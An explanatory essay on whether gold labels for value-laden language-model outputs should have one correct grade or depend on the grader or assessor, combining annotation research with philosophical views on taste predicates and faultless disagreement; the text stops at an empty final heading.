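# Should gold labels for value-laden model outputs be fixed or depend on the assessor?

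## Gold labels and value-laden outputs

A gold label is the grade that researchers and developers treat as correct when they test a language model or an automated judge (a second model that grades the first one's replies). For some tasks, nobody disputes the grade. For example, anyone who marks a reply wrong for naming Canberra as the capital of Australia has made a mistake. An output is value-laden when its grade depends partly on moral, political, cultural or aesthetic standards, such as when people grade whether a reply is respectful, fair or harmful. Competent people who read such a reply with equal care often grade it differently because each applies a different standard, meaning a set of values and thresholds for deciding when a reply has the quality in question.

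Does a value-laden output still have one correct grade for everyone, or can the correct grade depend on the assessor? Asking this clearly requires distinguishing the grader, who assigns a label while a team is building a dataset, from the assessor, who judges whether that label is right. They may be the same person, or the assessor may be a user who comes across the dataset years later and has never heard of the people who labelled it.

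### How teams make gold labels, and what they do with them

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects. In their account, a team first chooses its material and writes instructions, then recruits and trains graders and collects their labels. It checks quality, usually by measuring how often graders agree. Finally, in adjudication, it decides which labels to publish, and may keep all of them or merge several into one.

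Choices made before anyone assigns a grade can alter the result. One interviewee's team looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. They enlarged the stretch of text that counted as one item because graders agreed more often on longer passages, but this meant that a remark a lawyer repeated three times counted only once.

The word "gold" has more than one use. As Harvey and colleagues describe it, gold labels often come from experts who grade a small part of the data, and a label merged by majority vote is only "silver". Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) call the merged labels the "gold standard" in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. In both usages, a gold label is a grade that someone treats as correct, whatever its origin.

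*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) used graders to check each sentence of a model's answer against the source material. Two graders labelled every sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did, so a sentence could collect six labels. For a second round the team dropped its weaker graders, whom it identified with the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979 that estimates the true labels and each grader's error rate together. Each answer then took the strictest label of any of its sentences, so one contradicted sentence made the whole answer unfaithful. This procedure is sensible where the source either supports a sentence or does not. But the Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has a single true label, so it can assign a high error rate to a careful grader with an unusual standard, much as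 it would to a careless one.

Teams merge labels partly because their tools require it. Three of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed needed a single gold label for later work, even for items they believed were genuinely ambiguous.

Developers score a model by how often its answers match the gold labels. They also use human labels in training, for instance to fit a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer and so steers the language model towards it. Gold labels are also used to validate automated judges. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure: several people rate each item, the evaluators merge the ratings into one gold label, and the judge is considered to perform well if it often agrees with that label. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study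 of how models respond when users contradict them, one expert labelled 320 responses using the same codebook as the judge. A second expert independently labelled 100 of those responses to check whether people could apply the codebook consistently.

The choice of graders matters more for some uses of gold labels than for others. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared two pools of graders, crowdworkers and screened experts, who had chosen the better of two replies in a collection covering six models. The pools picked opposite winners in 9.2 percent of the 2,885 comparisons where each pool was unanimous. Over the whole collection, the figure ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 percent, depending on how ties within a pool are broken. Both pools still produced the same ranking of the six models because the reversals roughly cancelled in the averages, but Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would have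 had an 86 percent chance of changing somewhere. Disagreements have less room to cancel when the labels are used to validate a judge, since the judge has to match them item by item. All three judges that Jha tested agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by about four to seven percentage points, so whether a judge "agrees with humans" depends partly on which humans the team hired.

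### Early doubts about the single label

For a long time, researchers attributed disagreement among graders to poor labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) lists the usual explanations: a confusing task, or graders who were inexperienced, uninformed or biased. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, explains that majority voting became the default remedy because standard training measures a classifier's error against one right answer per item, and labelling platforms were built around that convention. Technically, keeping the full distribution of answers required changing only one line of code.

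Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, count among the early critiques a 2015 article in which Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty questioned whether items that crowdworkers label have a single truth. Basile and colleagues extended this doubt to evaluation, pointing out that people disagree even over apparently objective matters, such as a word's part of speech, and that some items have more than one correct answer. They objected to proposals to test models only on items that graders easily agree on, arguing that this throws away information and hides what the task is really like. This criticism led to perspectivism, the practice of keeping graders' differing labels instead of merging them.

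The critics had good evidence that graders disagree and that merging their grades hides the disagreement. That evidence does not settle whether a disputed item has one correct grade, and neither do some of the broader claims in this literature. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, argue that reference labels are always produced by particular arrangements of people and technology. That may well be true, but a team can still construct a single reference and hold every assessor to it.

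### Why two graders differ

Suppose a user asks a language model how to tell her father that she will skip a family religious ceremony, and the model advises her to tell him soon, kindly and without apologising. Two graders judge whether the reply is respectful. Ana says no because she thinks the advice treats the father's claim on his daughter too lightly. Ben says yes because he thinks respect requires telling the truth kindly. A year later, Ana has come to share Ben's standard and would grade the reply respectful, but the dataset still contains her original "no".

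In the wider pool, ten graders label 100 replies. Six hold Ben's standard and four hold Ana's original one. The two standards give the same grade on 70 replies and opposite grades on the other 30. If everyone applies their standard without error, all ten agree on the 70 and split six to four on the 30, so a majority vote labels those 30 by Ben's standard. If the team had picked three of the ten at random to grade everything, there would have been a one-in-three chance that most of them held Ana's original standard, which would have reversed all 30 labels.

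This example specifies why the graders differ. Real datasets rarely include that information, and it can't be inferred from the mismatch alone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that when a model's label differs from a human's, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the coding rule may allow several defensible readings. The same possibilities arise when two humans disagree.

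One of them may have made a mistake. Ben might have skimmed the reply at the end of a long shift, or pressed the wrong key. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which graders contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks, though some of the changed answers may not have been mistakes. According to *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), graders' understanding of a task also changes as they get used to the material and the guidelines.

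The item may also be ambiguous. "Is the reply respectful?" could mean respectful towards the father or towards the daughter who asked. If Ana had answered about him and Ben about her, both could be right, because they would have answered different questions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ambiguity from disagreement over an input that everyone understands. In the paper's example, the sentence "I hate boomers" is clear, but people still differ over whether boomers are a group that can be a target of hate speech.

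Information may also be missing. The ceremony might be a yearly dinner or a grandmother's memorial, and if the conversation leaves this out, Ana and Ben may each have filled the gap in their own way. More context would settle it. Harvey and colleagues call this source of trouble impossibility, and distinguish it from ambiguity by where the gap lies: in the data rather than in the instructions. (They also have a heading for labels that come from the wrong kind of grader, such as a model's labels in a study of human preferences. That concerns whom the team should have asked.)

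A slip calls for a second look, an ambiguous item for better instructions, and a gap in knowledge for more context. None of these repairs gives a reason to think that correctness varies with the assessor. But Ana and Ben might still give different grades after both have reread the reply, understood that the question is about respect for the father, and learned what the ceremony is, because they hold different standards. Only in this case is it hard to say what the correct grade is, or whether there is just one.

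How often do standards account for the difference? Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, had a trained linguist go through 2,574 tweets that five crowdworkers had failed to agree on when asked whether each was offensive. The linguist assigned a most likely reason to every one:

| Main reason assigned | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (beliefs, background, sensitivity to swearing or threats) | 1,699 | 66% |
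| Ambiguity (sarcasm, metaphor, word play and the like) | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Sloppy labelling | 12 | under 1% |

The linguist guessed at these reasons without questioning the graders. The linguist could infer personal bias from a tweet's divisive topic, which is weak evidence about any particular grader. About 40 percent of the tweets received more than one reason, and a second linguist who worked through 200 tweets agreed only moderately with the first. The near absence of slips probably reflects the strict quality control behind the original dataset, so it would be wrong to apply that last row to a hurried crowdsourcing job.

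The graders for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, sorted their own disagreements. Their answers were initially identical on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that differed but were compatible, agreement reached at least 72 percent on every question. They marked most of the remaining disagreements as subjective, usually meaning that they had interpreted the comment differently, which is closer to ambiguity than to a clash of standards. "Subjective" in this literature therefore covers more than differences in standards, and counts of subjective disagreements overstate those differences by an unknown amount.

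Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions as the remedy for subjectivity, as they do for ambiguity. A team can tell its graders which standard to apply, and Ana could apply Ben's without accepting it. The instructions then contain the value judgment that the graders used to make, though perhaps not all of it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that criteria without weights can leave open which of two replies should win.

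### Two places where standards enter

A model's output may make a value claim, such as "euthanasia is wrong". A grade for that output, such as "this reply is respectful", is a second value claim, about the reply rather than euthanasia. A grader can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, someone who thinks euthanasia is permissible may still find a reply condemning it respectful to the patient who asked.

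Either claim can also occur without the other. The advice to the daughter could consist entirely of facts about when the ceremony starts and who will attend, and Ana and Ben could still disagree about whether such a dry reply is respectful. Conversely, a grader who only has to say whether a reply takes a position on euthanasia is reporting a fact about the text, even if the position is contested. If the team asks whether the statement "euthanasia is wrong" is correct, the two claims are the same, because grading the statement correct means endorsing it.

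One can try to remove value claims from the output. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes preparing training data by rewriting contested statements as reports that someone made them. Whether a given person said that euthanasia is wrong has a definite answer, even if it is unclear whether the statement itself has one, and the proposal's accuracy guarantees cover only claims with definite truth values. But grading the output can still require a value judgment. For example, graders can disagree over whether it was respectful to give a dying patient an accurate report of a bishop's view of euthanasia.

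### Three candidate answers

A fixed label is one correct grade per output, the same for every assessor, which fits objectivism about values. A grader-indexed label is correct by the standard its grader held at the time. This fits contextualism, the view that an evaluative claim is true or false by the standard in force in the context where someone made it. An assessor-indexed label is correct or incorrect only by the standard of whoever is now assessing it, which fits assessment relativism.

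A statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) already lets the correct label depend, roughly, on the assessor. In one example, two people each judge the sentence "You're being ridiculous" twice. One marks it offensive both times, and the other marks it not offensive both times. Under the model, all four labels are valid because each matches its assessor's own standard.

The team's choice of answer makes no practical difference for the 70 replies where the standards coincide. It matters for the other 30, and when the team considers whether to correct Ana's year-old "no". With a fixed label, the "no" either was wrong when she entered it or is still right, and her change of mind doesn't affect which. With a grader-indexed label, it stays correct, provided the record shows whose standard it followed and when. With an assessor-indexed label, Ana should now count her earlier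 grade as incorrect, while a colleague who still holds Ana's original standard should count it as correct.

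## What a grade's correctness can depend on

Whether Ana's old "no" is still correct depends on what kind of claim a grade is. Philosophers of language have worked out the options in most detail for words of personal taste, such as "tasty" and "disgusting". Wyatt and Ulatowski's *Taste predicates and retraction data* sorts the options by what a speaker puts forward in using such a word and what sort of truth, if any, that can have. This gives five views rather than three, because contextualism comes in two versions and a further view, expressivism, denies that evaluative claims are true or false. Wyatt and Ulatowski call objectivism "absolutism". Judging respect differs from judging taste, and at least one argument about taste is weaker when applied to grading, but the structure of the five views still applies.

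### Worlds, times and standards

A proposition is what someone claims, as opposed to the words she uses to claim it. Its truth normally depends on how things are and on when one asks. "The father has replied" may be false on Monday and true on Tuesday. Philosophers call the list of things on which a proposition's truth depends a circumstance of evaluation. Dinges, in *Non-indexical contextualism, relativism and retraction*, puts two items on the list, a possible world (a complete way things might be) and a standard of taste. Dinges and Zakkou (2020), in *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates*, use a time and a standard. Together these make a triple ⟨w, t, s⟩, and the grade in the example follows this rule:

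*The reply is respectful* is true at ⟨w, t, s⟩ if and only if, in world w at time t, the reply is respectful by standard s.

A change in the facts over time is different from a change in the standard. Suppose the reply contains a word that was harmless when Ana read it and has since become an insult. The reply may then have been respectful a year ago and not be respectful now, by the same standard, because a fact about the word has changed. When Ana changed her mind, however, the text, the father and the ceremony stayed the same, and only the standard, s, changed. Dinges and Zakkou make this distinction in their account of "was true", in which the past tense shifts the time to the earlier date but keeps the speaker's present standard.

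The values in the triple can come from two situations. The context of use is the situation in which someone makes the claim, here Ana at her desk a year ago. The context of assessment is the situation in which someone judges that claim, here Ana today, or a developer who has never met her. In the simple versions of the views, a context's standard is the one its speaker or assessor holds at the time.

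### Five accounts of "this reply is respectful"

For an objectivist, the sentence expresses a proposition about the reply that doesn't refer to anyone's standard. It is true or false given the world and the time, so the triple either needs no s or needs only the one right value for it. In *Using "not tasty" at the Dinner Table*, Davies reports the definition of objectivism given by John MacFarlane, whose 2014 book is a leading defence of assessment relativism. On this definition, "tasty" is true of some things and false of others, and which things these are does not depend on the peculiar tastes of the speaker, the assessor or anyone else. It can still depend on the setting. What counts as tall differs between toddlers and basketball players, and MacFarlane lets "tasty" shift in the same way. A team could therefore hold that a reply to a grieving user must meet a higher standard than banter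 and still be objectivist, as long as the standard does not change with the grader.

Indexical contextualists think the sentence leaves a standard unstated, much as "it's nearby" leaves a place unstated. When Ana says that the reply is not respectful, she claims that it is not respectful by the standard she holds at that moment. That claim is true or false for everyone, so an assessor who dislikes Ana's standard should still agree that the reply fails it. But Ben's "respectful" is then a claim about Ben's standard, so he and Ana do not contradict each other. Many philosophers find that hard to believe, since the two seem to disagree.

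Nonindexical contextualists move the standard out of the claim and into the conditions for its truth. Ana and Ben are then talking about a single proposition, which she denies and he affirms:

A proposition is true as used in context C if and only if it is true at the world, time and standard of C.

In *Assessment-Sensitivity*, Wright (2016) gives the example of Tim, who says stewed rhubarb is delicious, and Paul, who says it isn't. An onlooker who accepts nonindexical contextualism can say both speak truly, since each claim fits its speaker's taste. Ana's "no" and Ben's "yes" would likewise both be correct entries.

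Assessment relativists keep the single proposition but take the standard from somewhere else:

A proposition is true as used in context C1 and assessed from context C2 if and only if it is true at the world and time of C1 and by the standard of C2.

Wright's onlooker now has to measure both men by his own taste, so he can no longer call them both right. Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson use types and tokens to contrast relativism with contextualism. A contextualist thinks the truth of a type, or form of words, varies with where someone utters it, while a relativist thinks the truth of a token, or particular utterance, varies with where someone evaluates it. In a dataset, the type is the label "not respectful", which any grader can use, and the token is the entry Ana made on a certain day. A contextualist expects the label to be correct in some graders' rows and incorrect in others, but thinks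 each entry has a settled status. A relativist thinks even a single entry has no settled status until someone assesses it.

Expressivists doubt that there is anything for a grade to be correct about. *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates* (Ninan, 2024) gives the example of someone who calls a crème caramel delicious. She is expressing a liking, which, unlike a belief, can't be true or false. On this view, Ana's label would express her disapproval of how the reply treats the father. That disapproval could be hasty or unreasonable, but not false.

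A familiar difficulty for expressivism is that people also use evaluative words without expressing an attitude. Someone who says "If the crème caramel was delicious, Bina will be pleased" conveys no liking, since they may never have tried it. Someone who states the release rule "if a reply is respectful, send it" likewise approves of no particular reply. Yet "respectful" has to mean the same in the rule as in a grade, or nobody could combine the two and conclude that the reply should be sent. Ninan's solution is a "lightweight" expressivism. It keeps a fairly standard account of what sentences mean, so the word makes the same contribution in both places, and it brings in attitudes only to explain what people do when they assert something. Ninan designed it to explain why people normally call food delicious only if they have tasted it, and points out that it is compatible with contextualism,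 relativism and purer forms of expressivism. A team can therefore accept that its graders express attitudes without deciding whether their labels are also correct or incorrect.

### Ana's old label under each view

Here is how each view treats the label that Ana entered before she came to share Ben's standard.

| View | What the old label put forward | Its status today |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | The reply is not respectful | Whatever the one right standard makes it, for every assessor |
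| Indexical contextualism | The reply is not respectful by the standard Ana held when she graded it | Correct, for every assessor |
| Nonindexical contextualism | The reply is not respectful | Correct as entered, because her standard at the time governs |
| Assessment relativism | The reply is not respectful | Incorrect as assessed by Ana now, correct as assessed by a colleague who holds her original standard |
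| Expressivism (in its pure form) | Nothing true or false; it expressed disapproval | Neither correct nor incorrect; Ana no longer disapproves |

Objectivism is the only one of these views on which Ana could have read the reply carefully, applied her own standard correctly and still have been wrong from the start. On this view, her change of mind may have been an improvement or a decline, and the change alone doesn't show which. An objectivist must also accept that all ten graders may be wrong about some of the 70 replies on which they agree.

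The old label is correct on both versions of contextualism, but they differ on how it relates to what Ana thinks now. On the indexical version, "not respectful" last year and "respectful" today are compatible, just as "I'm hungry" before lunch is compatible with "I'm not hungry" after it. On the nonindexical version, she now affirms exactly what she used to deny. It follows, according to Wright, that a speaker whose earlier claim was correct by the standard in force when she made it should regard herself as having made it truly. But Dinges adds that a nonindexical contextualist can also let Ana say "what I said is false", because the word "false", when she uses it today, depends on today's standard.

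This is awkward for gold labels, which are used both to record that a grader graded correctly and to set the answer that a model has to match. On nonindexical contextualism, Ana's old "no" records that she graded correctly, but it does not give the answer she would be right to give today. If an automated judge now grades the reply "respectful", the mismatch with her old label is no evidence that the judge is wrong by her present standard.

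The choice between nonindexical contextualism and assessment relativism makes no difference while people are grading. As Wright observes, anyone making a claim is also in a position to assess it at that moment, so the context of use and the context of assessment coincide, and no rule about making claims can distinguish the two views. (MacFarlane instead distinguishes them by a rule about when people must take claims back.) In the simple versions of both views, a grader should enter whatever her own standard yields. The team can therefore write instructions for graders without choosing between the views, but it has to choose once someone asks whether an old label still counts as correct.

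### What a dataset would have to store

Each view needs a different kind of record. An objectivist needs one label per item, perhaps with a date in case a harmless word becomes an insult. A contextualist needs a label for each combination of item, grader and date, because these three together identify the standard that applied to the label. An assessment relativist needs a way to work out a grade from the item and the current assessor's standard. For an expressivist, a label records someone's attitude, and a model that matches the label has predicted that attitude.

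Perspectivist datasets often record who gave each label. This gives contextualists the information they need, but it doesn't make the labels assessor-indexed. Suppose the team stored all 1,000 labels from ten graders on 100 replies, each with a name and a date. A new user, Carla, wants to know whether a model's verdicts are correct as she assesses them, but none of the labels is hers. Ana can find her own grades, but they are from last year, and on all 30 contested replies they are the opposite of what her present standard gives.

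Stored labels can still help the team estimate Carla's grades. Because this pool holds only two standards, the team could tell which one Carla holds from her grade on a single contested reply, provided she holds either. It could then fill in her grades on the other 29 from graders who share her standard. If it gave her five replies picked at random from the 100, the chance of including at least one contested reply would be about 84 percent. But the team needs Carla's own grade to choose between the standards, and the grades it copies are only predictions. A copied grade is wrong if Carla's standard gives a different one, however many graders in the pool agreed on it.

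A team could get closer by tying grades to standards instead of people. If it wrote both standards down precisely enough for anyone to apply, it could work out 200 grades in advance, two for each reply, and let Carla choose the column that fits her standard. That would work for an assessment relativist as long as every assessor held one of the two standards. If an assessor held a different one, someone would have to grade the replies again by that standard.

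A grader's name and the date of grading can identify the wrong standard when she is following instructions. Suppose the guidelines tell Ana to grade by Ben's standard, and she labels an output "respectful" because it meets his standard, though not her own. Simple contextualism has the odd result that her label would be incorrect. Wright gives a similar example in which Paul, who dislikes rhubarb, insincerely defers to Tim and calls it delicious. On simple contextualism, the claim is false when Paul makes it, though it is true when Tim does. Dinges and Zakkou describe flexible versions of contextualism on which a context can select a standard other than the speaker's own, such as that of an idealised version of her, of the most prominent person in the conversation or of a group. For a grader under instructions, the natural choice is the standard in the guidelines, and the dataset should then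 record which version of the guidelines she used.

A team's choice of label format doesn't show whether it thinks a grade's correctness depends on the assessor. A team may publish one label per item only because its software accepts nothing else. An objectivist, who thinks each item has one right grade, has good reason to keep every grader's label as evidence of what that grade is.

### MacFarlane's case against a single right answer

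As Davies presents his argument, MacFarlane rejects objectivism about taste, the view that one standard is right and people who apply another are mistaken. Someone who has tried a food calls it "tasty" if its flavour pleases her and "not tasty" if it doesn't. People differ a great deal in what pleases them, so if tastiness did not depend on anyone's likes and dislikes, a large share of these verdicts would be false, and consulting one's own pleasure would be an evidently unreliable way to find out what is tasty. MacFarlane thinks it implausible that people would rely on such a method.

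The argument depends heavily on the premise about usage. MacFarlane supports it partly with examples of remarks that sound odd, such as when someone who has never been able to stand durian wonders whether it might be tasty. He also argues that people use the word to sort foods so they can decide what to eat, which would make little sense if the sorting ignored what they enjoy.

In the grading example, an objectivist has to accept that between 120 and 180 of the 300 labels are incorrect, even though nobody was careless. The graders split six to four on each of the 30 contested replies, so either four or six of them are wrong each time.

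One can accept this consequence, as does Hirvonen, whom Davies cites as arguing that speakers do use "tasty" as objectivists suppose and that it is not implausible that they are systematically mistaken. Davies's own defence avoids mass error by considering a setting where people don't judge food by their own pleasure. In some families, disliking the food is no excuse for leaving it, but a fault in the food can be, such as sogginess in a pastry that ought to be dry. Someone who offers "this is not tasty" as an excuse must be able to say what is wrong with the food. If she can say only that she doesn't like it, her claim was unwarranted. Speakers in this setting are trying to detect features that the food has or lacks regardless of who eats it, and they can plausibly do so some of the time. The charge that they rely on an evidently unreliable method therefore no longer applies.

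Davies answers the objection that these diners are merely being polite by distinguishing a diner who knows the pastry is soggy and keeps quiet to spare the cook from one who keeps quiet because she knows that nothing is wrong with it. Politeness explains only the first diner's silence. The defence is still modest, since it covers only "not tasty" in one kind of setting and doesn't answer MacFarlane's argument elsewhere.

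Grading for respect is more like the argument at this dinner table than like choosing a dessert. If a colleague asks Ana what is wrong with the reply, she needs a better reason than not liking it. It also makes sense to wonder whether a reply that annoys you might still be respectful, whereas the question about durian sounds odd. This makes MacFarlane's premise about usage, and so his argument, weaker for respectfulness than for taste. But an objectivist can't use Davies's defence to work out which grade is right for the 30 contested replies. Diners who argue about whether the pastry is soggy already agree that pastry should be dry. Ana and Ben both see that the reply advises against apologising, but they disagree about whether this makes it disrespectful, and reading the text more closely won't settle that.

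### Hybrid and flexible views

Some philosophers have concluded that no simple view fits everything people say, and have combined or loosened the simple views. Dinges and Zakkou propose hybrid relativism, which gives sentences like "licorice is tasty" two readings. Contextualism fits a person who says it when a friend asks what treat to buy her, since she can later explain that she was only saying she likes licorice. Relativism fits a person who says it in an argument about licorice, since she can insist that it *is* tasty. They introduced the view because participants in their experiments split about evenly over whether a speaker's earlier taste claim had been true or false once her taste had changed.

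If "respectful" works like this, whether Ana's old label is still correct depends on what the team asked her. If they asked "How respectful do you find this reply?", they invited a report about herself, which stays correct even if she later changes her mind. If they asked "Is this reply respectful?", both readings are possible, and the label alone doesn't show which was intended. On the relativist reading, her old "no" is incorrect as she assesses it now.

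Flexible relativism loosens a different part of the theory by letting assessors judge a claim from their own present position or from another, such as the speaker's when she spoke. Beddor and Egan (2018), in *Might do better*, developed it for claims about what might be the case, whose truth depends on someone's information instead of someone's values. For example, Alex is looking for lost keys and says that they might be in the car. Billy answers that he still had them when they came into the house. In one version, Alex admits that she was wrong. In another, Billy irritably adds "Why did you say that?", and Alex defends her remark by saying that she never said the keys *were* in the car, only that they might be. Simple relativism accounts for the first version, where Alex judges her remark by what she has just learned, but not the second. Flexible relativism also accounts for the second,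 because Alex may judge her remark by what she knew when she made it.

Such a view looks hard to refute because it fits either response from Alex. If she takes her remark back, she was using her present information, and if she stands by it, she was using her earlier information. Beddor and Egan raise this worry themselves, conceding that without an account of when assessors use which position, the theory fits the data only by giving up its predictions. They answer that the position assessors use depends on the question under discussion. While Alex and Billy are trying to find the keys, her present information matters, and she should call her earlier remark false. Once Billy asks why she said it, the issue is whether she spoke reasonably, and her earlier information matters instead. This gives the theory a testable prediction, that people's verdicts should shift when the question changes,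 even if the remark and the facts stay the same. Beddor and Egan went on to test it.

The reply answers the worry only in part. The rule holds other things being equal, and Beddor and Egan allow that other pressures compete with it, such as a charitable preference for the position that makes a speaker right. When the question is unclear, they expect people to waver and to differ from one another. The theory can therefore be properly tested only in cases that make the question explicit and hold those pressures steady.

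Hybrid relativism needs a similar rule for choosing between its two readings. Dinges and Zakkou suggest that listeners tend to pick the more negative one. "It isn't tasty" is harsher if it invites the listener to share the verdict than if it only reports the speaker's dislike, so the relativist reading should be more common for negative claims than for positive ones. They admit that their support for this tendency is intuitive. Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, later reworded the answer options and found that responses favoured contextualism instead of splitting evenly. This removes much of the reason for believing in two readings. It doesn't strictly refute them, because a defender can say that the new wording steered people towards the contextualist reading by mentioning what the speaker had liked at the time. The complaint about falsifiability applies most strongly to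 that kind of defence.

Beddor and Egan's rule has a natural counterpart in maintaining a dataset, though values may not behave like information about lost keys. If the team is checking whether Ana did her job properly last year, it should use the standard she held then, and her "no" counts as correct. If it is deciding whether the model should send this reply to people today, it has no special reason to use her old standard, and the same "no" may be incorrect for the people now assessing it. Unlike Alex and Billy, the team can write down which of the two questions it is asking before anyone looks at the label.

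## When two graders really disagree

Ana and Ben grade the same reply before Ana changes her mind. She enters "not respectful" and he enters "respectful". They seem to contradict each other, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers call this a faultless disagreement. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines it as a situation where one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault.

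Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, distinguishes two ways to be at fault. Someone can form an opinion badly, for example by trusting a poor memory, or the opinion itself can be false. Either can happen without the other, since two mistakes in a sum may cancel out and give the right answer, and careful reasoning may lead to a false conclusion. Ana and Ben both read the reply carefully and understood the question, so neither formed an opinion badly. The remaining question is whether one of their labels is false.

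### An argument that one of them is mistaken

Kölbel gives a short proof that no disagreement is faultless. Applied to Ana and Ben, it has four assumptions:

1. Ben believes that the reply is respectful, and Ana believes that it is not.
2. It is true that the reply is respectful if and only if the reply is respectful.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that is not true.
4. If a conclusion follows from a claim and also follows from the claim's negation, the conclusion holds.

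If the reply is respectful, Ana's belief is false; if not, Ben's is. Either way, one of them is mistaken, even if no one can find out which.

| View | Response to the proof |
|---|---|
| Objectivism | Accepts it: one of the two is mistaken |
| Indexical contextualism | Rejects 1: each grader has a belief about their own standard |
| Nonindexical contextualism | Changes 3: the mistake is to believe something untrue by one's own standard |
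| Assessment relativism | Accepts it from each assessor's position, but which grader is mistaken varies with the assessor |
| Expressivism (in its pure form) | Rejects 1: the labels express attitudes that can't be true or false |
| Intuitionistic logic | Rejects 4 |

An objectivist still has to explain why some disagreements feel faultless. Kölbel observes that when two people disagree about how many people are in a room, they assume someone has miscounted, but when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty, they don't assume anyone has made a mistake. The objectivist can say that in disputes like the one about sardines, both people did everything they should have, and one of them still ended up with a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling because it is hard to see how a flawless method with no missing evidence could lead to a falsehood, and a flawless thinker should at least have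 held back from forming a view. Ana isn't unsure, so the objectivist can't resolve the puzzle in her case by pointing out that labelling forms often lack an "unsure" button.

Wright once tried to weaken the conclusion with intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every claim is either true or false. In that logic one can still prove that the graders aren't both right, but one can't infer that either Ana or Ben is mistaken. A team that reasoned this way would deny that both labels are right without concluding that one of them is wrong. Kölbel objects that this only lets the intuitionist stay silent when an objectivist insists that one of the two is mistaken, and doesn't make the disagreement faultless. Wright no longer thinks the proposal is satisfactory. He objects that if Ana's opinion is incompatible with Ben's, she seems committed to regarding his as mistaken.

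### Contradiction and accuracy

MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, shows that two people don't necessarily disagree when one accepts a proposition that the other rejects. Suppose someone says at two o'clock that Joe is sitting, and someone else denies it at three. If the truth of a proposition can change with time, the second person has rejected the same proposition that the first accepted. But they don't disagree, because one is talking about Joe at two and the other about Joe at three.

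For real disagreement, MacFarlane therefore also requires that the acceptance and the rejection cannot both be accurate. An acceptance is accurate if the proposition is true at the world, time and other circumstances relevant to judging that act. If Joe sat at two and stood at three, an acceptance at two and a rejection at three of the proposition that Joe is sitting could both be accurate.

He offers this only as a working account, since it has counterexamples. Suppose Mary accepts at noon that the number of flies in the room is odd or even, and Tom rejects this at midnight. Tom can't be accurate, so they can't both be accurate, yet they don't disagree, because they are talking about different times. Palmira proposes that two people disagree if and only if the accuracy of one person's attitude would by itself make the other's inaccurate. This seems to handle the example, because Mary's being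 right about noon doesn't make Tom wrong about midnight.

On nonindexical contextualism, Ana's and Ben's labels can both be accurate, because each is judged by the standard of the grader who gave it. Wright compares this to someone in New York saying that the weather is stiflingly hot while someone in Scotland says that it is cool. He tests for genuine disagreement by asking whether each party, if rational, would treat a reason to think the other is judging correctly as a reason to think herself mistaken. Ana and Ben fail this test on this view, because Ana can accept that Ben's label is correct by his standard without doubting her own label.

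Under assessment relativism, Ana and Ben really disagree, because any assessor, including Carla, can count only one of their two labels as correct. Wright objects that the view keeps the disagreement only by giving up the idea that it is faultless, since Ana and Ben must each judge the other mistaken.

A relativist can reply that an incorrect label need not reflect badly on the grader, because Ana and Ben each entered the label their own standard gave, as they should have. This reply falls short of the ordinary idea that neither of them is mistaken, but it lets a team count Ana's label as incorrect for Carla without lowering Ana's quality score.

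### Are they talking past each other?

Indexical contextualists can easily explain why neither grader is at fault, but they have trouble explaining why the two disagree. MacFarlane argues that if Ana's label is about her standard and Ben's is about his, they disagree no more than one person who says "My name is John" and another who says "My name is not John". Yet Ana could naturally tell Ben "That's wrong", which would be out of place if he had only said that the reply meets his own standard.

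One contextualist answer is that people in a conversation share a standard, which shifts as they talk. On this view, Ben affirms exactly what Ana denies. Even if they have no shared standard, they may be arguing to establish one. MacFarlane thinks this answer works fairly well within a conversation but not beyond it. When he was ten he called fish sticks delicious, and now he says they aren't. He seems to disagree with his younger self, even though they were never in a conversation that could have given them a shared standard.

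Graders usually work alone and may never hear of one another, so this limitation matters a great deal for labels. But written guidelines can still give them a shared standard. If the guidelines define "respectful" precisely enough, Ana and Ben disagree about whether the reply meets that definition, and one of them is mistaken. Where the definition leaves the case open, the objection that they are talking past each other applies again.

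Dan López de Sa proposed another answer, that people who use words like "disgusting" presuppose that their listeners share their standard. Their claims sound contradictory because they would contradict each other if the presupposition held. Marques (2015), herself a contextualist, objects in *Disagreeing in context* that the impression of disagreement should then disappear once people realise that their standards differ. It does disappear for "rich". Suppose Didi calls a woman who has won a million dollars rich and Naomi says she isn't. Once each learns how much money the other has in mind, they have nothing left to dispute. But two excellent cooks who differ over whether cow's tongue is disgusting still seem to disagree after they find out that their tastes differ. Zakkou (2019), who also defends contextualism, concedes in *Denial and retraction* that even its most promising versions had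 trouble explaining why people deny each other's taste claims. To address this, she adds an account of what speakers convey beyond the literal content of their claims.

### Conflicting attitudes

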